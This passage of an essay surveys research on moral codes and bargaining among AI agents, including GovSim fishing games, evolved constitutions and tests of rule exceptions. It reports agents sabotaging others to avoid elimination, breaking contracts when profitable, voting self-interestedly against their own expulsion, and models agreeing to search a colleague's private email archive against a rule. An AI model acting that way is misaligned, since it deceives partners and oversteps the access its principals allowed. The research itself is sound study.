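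Suppose a camera robot and a cleaning robot each choose one of two corridors. The camera robot gets 2 points if they share a corridor and 1 if they don't, while the cleaning robot gets 2 if it is alone and 1 if they share. Either robot can instead block the junction, which gives both of them 0. No fixed assignment of corridors is stable, because one robot would always gain by switching. A law that bans only blocking is stable, because it guarantees each robot at least 1 point. Tennenholtz proved that some encounters have a stable law but no stable convention, so a rule that leaves agents more freedom can be easier to keep. Other encounters have no stable law.

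A code can also change what actions are worth. *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games* (Davoust and Rovatsos, 2020) defines a social contract as a scheme of rewards and fines that must lead self-interested players to a result as good, by some chosen moral standard, as the best one in the original game. The scheme must also pay out no more than the game produces and leave no player worse off than without it.

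If the standard is the highest total payoff, they conclude that a suitable contract exists for any game. They assume that players can pay one another in something like money, and that everyone can predict how the game would go without a contract. Their method works as follows for the trader and the paperclip maker:

1. Without a contract they raid each other and get 1 each, a total of 2.
2. If both leave the other's property alone, the total is 4. Each receives the 1 it would have had anyway plus half of the extra 2, which makes 2.
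3. They share the total from every other outcome in the same proportions. If only one of them raids, the total is 3, so each ends up with 1.5.
4. Leaving property alone now pays better whatever the other does. It brings 2 instead of 1.5 if the other does the same, and 1.5 instead of 1 if the other raids.

This recipe fails in the stag hunt described earlier if both hunters would otherwise hunt hares. It still gives each of them 2 for hunting hares and 1.5 for hunting the stag alone, so neither has a reason to switch first. A fine of more than 1 for hunting hares would solve the problem, so the general result can still hold with heavier fines.

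Other moral standards are harder to satisfy by contract. Suppose Ruth alone decides between an outcome worth 10 to her and 1 to her neighbour, and an outcome worth 5 to each. Someone who cares most about the worst-off person prefers the equal outcome. But Ruth will choose the 10, and because the equal outcome has a lower total, her neighbour can't fully compensate her for giving it up without ending up with less than 1. Any contract she accepts must leave her with 10 and her neighbour with 1.

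Davoust and Rovatsos prove that any standard that sometimes ranks a smaller total above a larger one fails in some games of this kind. If the original outcome wastes something, a contract can usually improve on it, but perhaps only slightly. For example, with another option worth 11.1 in total, a contract could raise the neighbour's payoff from 1 to 1.1.

### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

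The logging firm and the conservation trust could not agree on whether to add up their gains, multiply them or compare concessions. Stastny, Riché and colleagues (2021) found the same kind of disagreement among small learning programs in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They were considering companies that train their systems separately and then let them interact.

One of the games was a repeated version of "Bach or Stravinsky", in which two players get nothing unless they choose the same concert. In this version, Bach gives the higher total and Stravinsky is better for the worse-off player. Nash's solution can differ from both. With payoffs of 4 and 1 for Bach and 2 and 2 for Stravinsky, for example, it is to toss a coin between the two concerts.

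In the other bargaining game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid with two coins. The agents can pick up one coin only by working together, and that coin benefits one of them more. Only the agent of the matching colour can pick up the other coin. Always taking the shared coin gives the highest total benefit, while a more equal plan sometimes lets the disadvantaged agent take its own coin.

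One type of agent learned the best plan under a given fairness norm, followed it, and punished partners who departed from it. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs. The pairs usually cooperated in the repeated prisoner's dilemma and an ordinary coin game, which each have one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, the pairs' scores fell slightly when both agents had learned the same norm and sharply when they had learned different ones. Some agents in the coin game mistook their partner's idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

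Stastny and colleagues then gave agents a set of norms instead of a single norm. If the partner seemed to be following a different norm, the agent picked again at random from its own set, and it punished only what still looked like cheating. When two agents both accept the same two norms, each new pick matches half the time, so they need two picks on average. In Bach or Stravinsky, only pairs with no norm in common still failed.

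However, a flexible agent ends up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one, even if it prefers another. Each company therefore has some reason to train a stubborn agent, but two stubborn agents with different norms get nothing.

These programs were very simple by today's standards, and the researchers let them know each other's payoffs. A language model can ask its partner which norm it follows, but the partner may lie, and even an honest answer does not remove the advantage of being stubborn.

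### Hutchins's test bed and codes that evolve

Hutchins proposed a richer experiment in the 2024 essay that introduced the paperclip maker. Agents would learn by trial and error to pursue their own objectives in a simulated world with trade, specialized work and combat. Each group would have a moral code in a formal language, so that a program could detect every violation and other agents could see it. The codes would evolve, with changes surviving if they made the group more successful.

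Agents in this world would learn to exploit loopholes while the code slowly changed to protect the group. Hutchins particularly wanted to study this contest, which the usual prisoner's dilemma leaves out because it does not separate a code from a strategy. He planned to assign each group its code because he thought negotiating one was "probably beyond the capability of current LLMs" (large language models) and would be expensive to simulate anyway.

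Earlier simulations contained parts of this design. In *Social Motives and Social Contracts in Cooperative Survival Games*, Scott, Dubied and Pitt modelled a tower in which a platform of food stops at each floor on its way down. The agents range from altruists, who take nothing, to narcissists, who take as much as they can. Neighbours can propose simple treaties, such as taking at most 5 units of food for 5 days if their health is at least 60.

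Communication, sociable motives and treaties together raised life expectancy in the tower. From time to time all the agents moved to random floors, so even a selfish agent near the top had a reason to accept limits. But the program made every agent keep its treaties, so the simulation doesn't test the argument of Hobbes's Foole.

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead built morality into the agents' objectives. One type of agent got a reward equal to both players' total payoff. In their prisoner's dilemma, a lone cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 4, while two defectors get 2 each. Such an agent should therefore cooperate even with someone who exploits it every time, because cooperating gives a total of 5 and defecting gives 4. A code can avoid this by requiring cooperation only with those who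 return it.

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to Hutchins's plan. Six language-model agents, split into two teams, live on a small grid. One team needs wood for a shelter, and the other needs stone and gems for a market. Every ten turns, an "Overseer" eliminates whichever agent has contributed least to its team's project, so an agent can save itself by sabotaging others.

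The researchers compared four sets of rules. The first told agents to sabotage, hoard and look after themselves. The second told them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the third after reading a description of the game. The fourth evolved over 30 rounds. A language model studied how agents had behaved and proposed changes to the rules, and the more successful sets were kept. The score rewarded productivity and survival and subtracted points for conflict, with a maximum of 0.6.

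| Rules | Score | Project work completed | Actions spent on communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sabotage and hoard** | 0.000 | 26% | 10.2% |
| **Be helpful, harmless and honest** | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| **Written by Claude** | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| **Evolved** | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

Agents trying to be helpful wasted turns announcing where they were. The most important evolved rule was to immediately deposit any resources their team needed. Because everyone followed it, agents could predict their teammates' actions without talking to them.

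These results favour rules that are easy to apply, but not necessarily short codes, since the evolved set had seven rules and the vague set had three. The comparison also exaggerates the benefit of specific rules, because the researchers optimized the evolved rules, but not the vague ones, for this score. "Deposit resources immediately" is closer to a strategy than a moral code. The two teams had different objectives, but they needed different materials, so they had little to bargain over.

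### Codes that agents write for themselves

In *Internal vs. External*, three of the same researchers (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) then compared evolved rules with rules that the agents wrote. The agents began without a code. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, and a majority vote decided which to adopt.

In one of the games, six players each received 10 tokens per round. They could keep these or put them into a shared pool, which the game multiplied and divided equally. If the multiplier is 1.5 and everyone contributes everything, each player gets 15. If it is 0.75, each gets 7.5 and would have done better to keep the 10. The researchers evolved a code for a multiplier of 1.5 and used it unchanged at lower ones.

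| Multiplier | Score with no code | Score with the agents' own code | Score with the evolved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.5** | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| **1.0** | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| **0.75** | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

The evolved code required players to contribute all 10 tokens and to punish anyone who gave less. At a multiplier of 0.75, it made them waste tokens and punish those who refused to. The agents who wrote their own rules could see the multiplier, and in all three cases they did better than agents without a code. Their success is a good argument for letting the parties revise a binding rule when circumstances change.

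Players could also spend a token to take three from someone else. Across 30 runs in three games, the agents never proposed a rule that used this kind of punishment, although they suggested minimum contributions and a 5 percent penalty for giving too little. Niranjani and colleagues think that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. Another possible reason is that the game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, which made it dangerous to spend tokens on punishment. All the agents also ran on one model, GPT-OSS-120B, which may simply tend to be lenient.

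In a third game, agents traded goods without knowing how much others valued them. Neither kind of code made a significant difference. Each trade depended on what the two traders wanted, so a general rule could do little to help.

### Sharing a lake

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced GovSim in 2024 to test whether language-model agents could share a resource without destroying it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a version in which a lake holds up to 100 units of fish. Each agent decides how much to catch, and the remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. The lake collapses if it falls below 5 units, and a game lasts at most 12 rounds.

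GovSim can give agents a universalization hint, which tells each agent what would happen to the lake if everyone caught as much as it was about to. If five agents each take 10 units from a full lake of 100, the remaining 50 grow back to 100. If each takes 15, the remaining 25 grow to 50, and another catch of the same size would empty the lake. Levine and colleagues consider this approach promising for some shared-resource problems.

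*Theory of Scene* leaves the hint out of its own tests because the hint gives agents reasoning they should be able to produce themselves. An agent that does better with the hint can use the answer to "what if everyone did this?", but it might never ask the question unprompted. Also, the agents in GovSim all want fish, so the game does not test universalization among agents with different objectives.

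Later versions of GovSim added elections, sanctions and reputations, but the experimenters still chose or limited the institutions. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents wrote laws as short computer programs. A checker tested each law, and the agents saw a summary of its effects. If a majority approved, the law ran automatically in every later round. Laws could limit catches, fine agents, move savings between them or expel a member. Each agent needed 7 units a round, and any agent that could not cover this from its catch or savings left the game permanently.

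Rehm ran the game 40 times in each condition, using eight language models. The table shows how often a group lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Fish available | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| **More than enough for five** | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| **Just enough on average** | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| **Eventually too little for five** | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the plentiful lake is encouraging but uncertain, since it was not statistically significant after Rehm corrected for six comparisons. In the poorest lake, the sustainable catch fell to 28 units, enough for exactly four agents, so at least one agent had to leave unless the group had large savings.

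The agents understood this well enough to propose expulsions but seldom approved them. Across all three lakes, laws whose preview named someone to expel made up 16.9 percent of proposals, and only 1.6 percent of these passed. Self-interest was part of the reason. The model Qwen 3.5 122B voted for its own bills 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent, but only 3 percent when it named the bill's author.

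Rehm then varied when one expulsion law would take effect. Agents approved it 8 percent of the time if it would expel someone immediately, so that the preview named the victim, and 55 percent of the time if it would expel someone only in a later crisis. The gap remained when agents could read the law's full code, and most of them described the expulsion correctly in their own words.

The veil of uncertainty seems to explain the extra votes, but they are poor evidence that the law is fair, because it is no less harsh for the person eventually expelled. The agents' values were also unstable. In another test, changing one sentence of the instructions raised their willingness to vote for their own removal from 2.5 percent to 91 percent.

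In the poorest lake, allowing the agents to reason at greater length raised the success rate from 2.5 to 27.5 percent (11 of 40 runs), and so did giving the group a treasury of 100 units. All 11 groups that succeeded with longer reasoning had expelled someone, while ten of the 11 that succeeded with a treasury kept all five members. The success rate doesn't reflect this difference, which would matter to almost anyone choosing a society to live in.

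### Making agreements and keeping them

Language models can now propose rules, argue about them and vote, which is much of what Hutchins left out of his 2024 test bed. They are less good at bargaining. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), language-model agents got less out of their contracts than a simple program that conceded by a fixed method. The agents also failed to specify what should happen if circumstances changed, although ordinary language would have let them. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) likewise reports poor performance when the parties' situations were asymmetric.

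The agents in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* also broke contracts when it suited them, much as the Foole would. The paper concludes that such agents will need real incentives to comply, partly because their owners may profit from letting them cheat. Rehm's laws avoid this problem because they run automatically in a simulated lake, but most promises can't be carried out that way.

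### Four ways to judge an exception

Levine and colleagues tested whether language models could tell when to follow a rule and when to imagine a bargain instead. They used 120 easy and 120 hard cases about AI assistants. In one hard case, an assistant needs an old work email to save a project worth $1.2 million in bonuses. The email is in the personal archive of a teammate who can't be reached. The assistant knows it should not search colleagues' archives, but if the project is saved, the teammate would share in the bonuses and keep her job for two more years. In the easy cases, breaking the rule did more harm and brought a small benefit to only one side.

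Four models, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini, judged the cases under four prompts. The minimal prompt asked only for a yes or no. Another told the model to apply only simple rules, and a third told it to simulate a negotiation between everyone affected. The last let the model choose between rules and negotiation, and recommended negotiation if the case was unusual and the stakes were at least moderate. The researchers measured effort by counting output tokens, the small pieces of text a model produces.

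| Prompt | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimal** | Nearly perfect | Fairly good | Very few |
| **Rules only** | Nearly perfect | Low | Few |
| **Simulated bargaining** | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Most |
| **Choice of method** | Nearly perfect | High | In between |

The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being able to choose a method. In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 refused to retrieve the email under the minimal and rules-only prompts but agreed under the other two.

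The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers decided which answers were correct. They drafted the cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models they tested, and defined the right answer as the one that benefited everyone involved. That made "yes" correct in every hard case and "no" correct in every easy one. The bargaining prompt told models to look for mutual benefit and treat the result as the moral answer, while the rules-only prompt told them to ignore everything except rules. High and low scores on the hard cases therefore mostly show that the models followed instructions. The choice-of-method prompt is more informative because the models had to recognize which cases deserved more thought, and they often did.

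Someone who thinks privacy rules should be binding could also reject the official answer about Chloe. Under the bargaining prompt, models had to assume that their decision would not set a precedent, but employees could not rely on their archives staying private if assistants searched them whenever the owner seemed likely to agree. Chloe's employer could avoid the problem by asking staff in advance whether an assistant may search their archives in an emergency and who else must approve the search.
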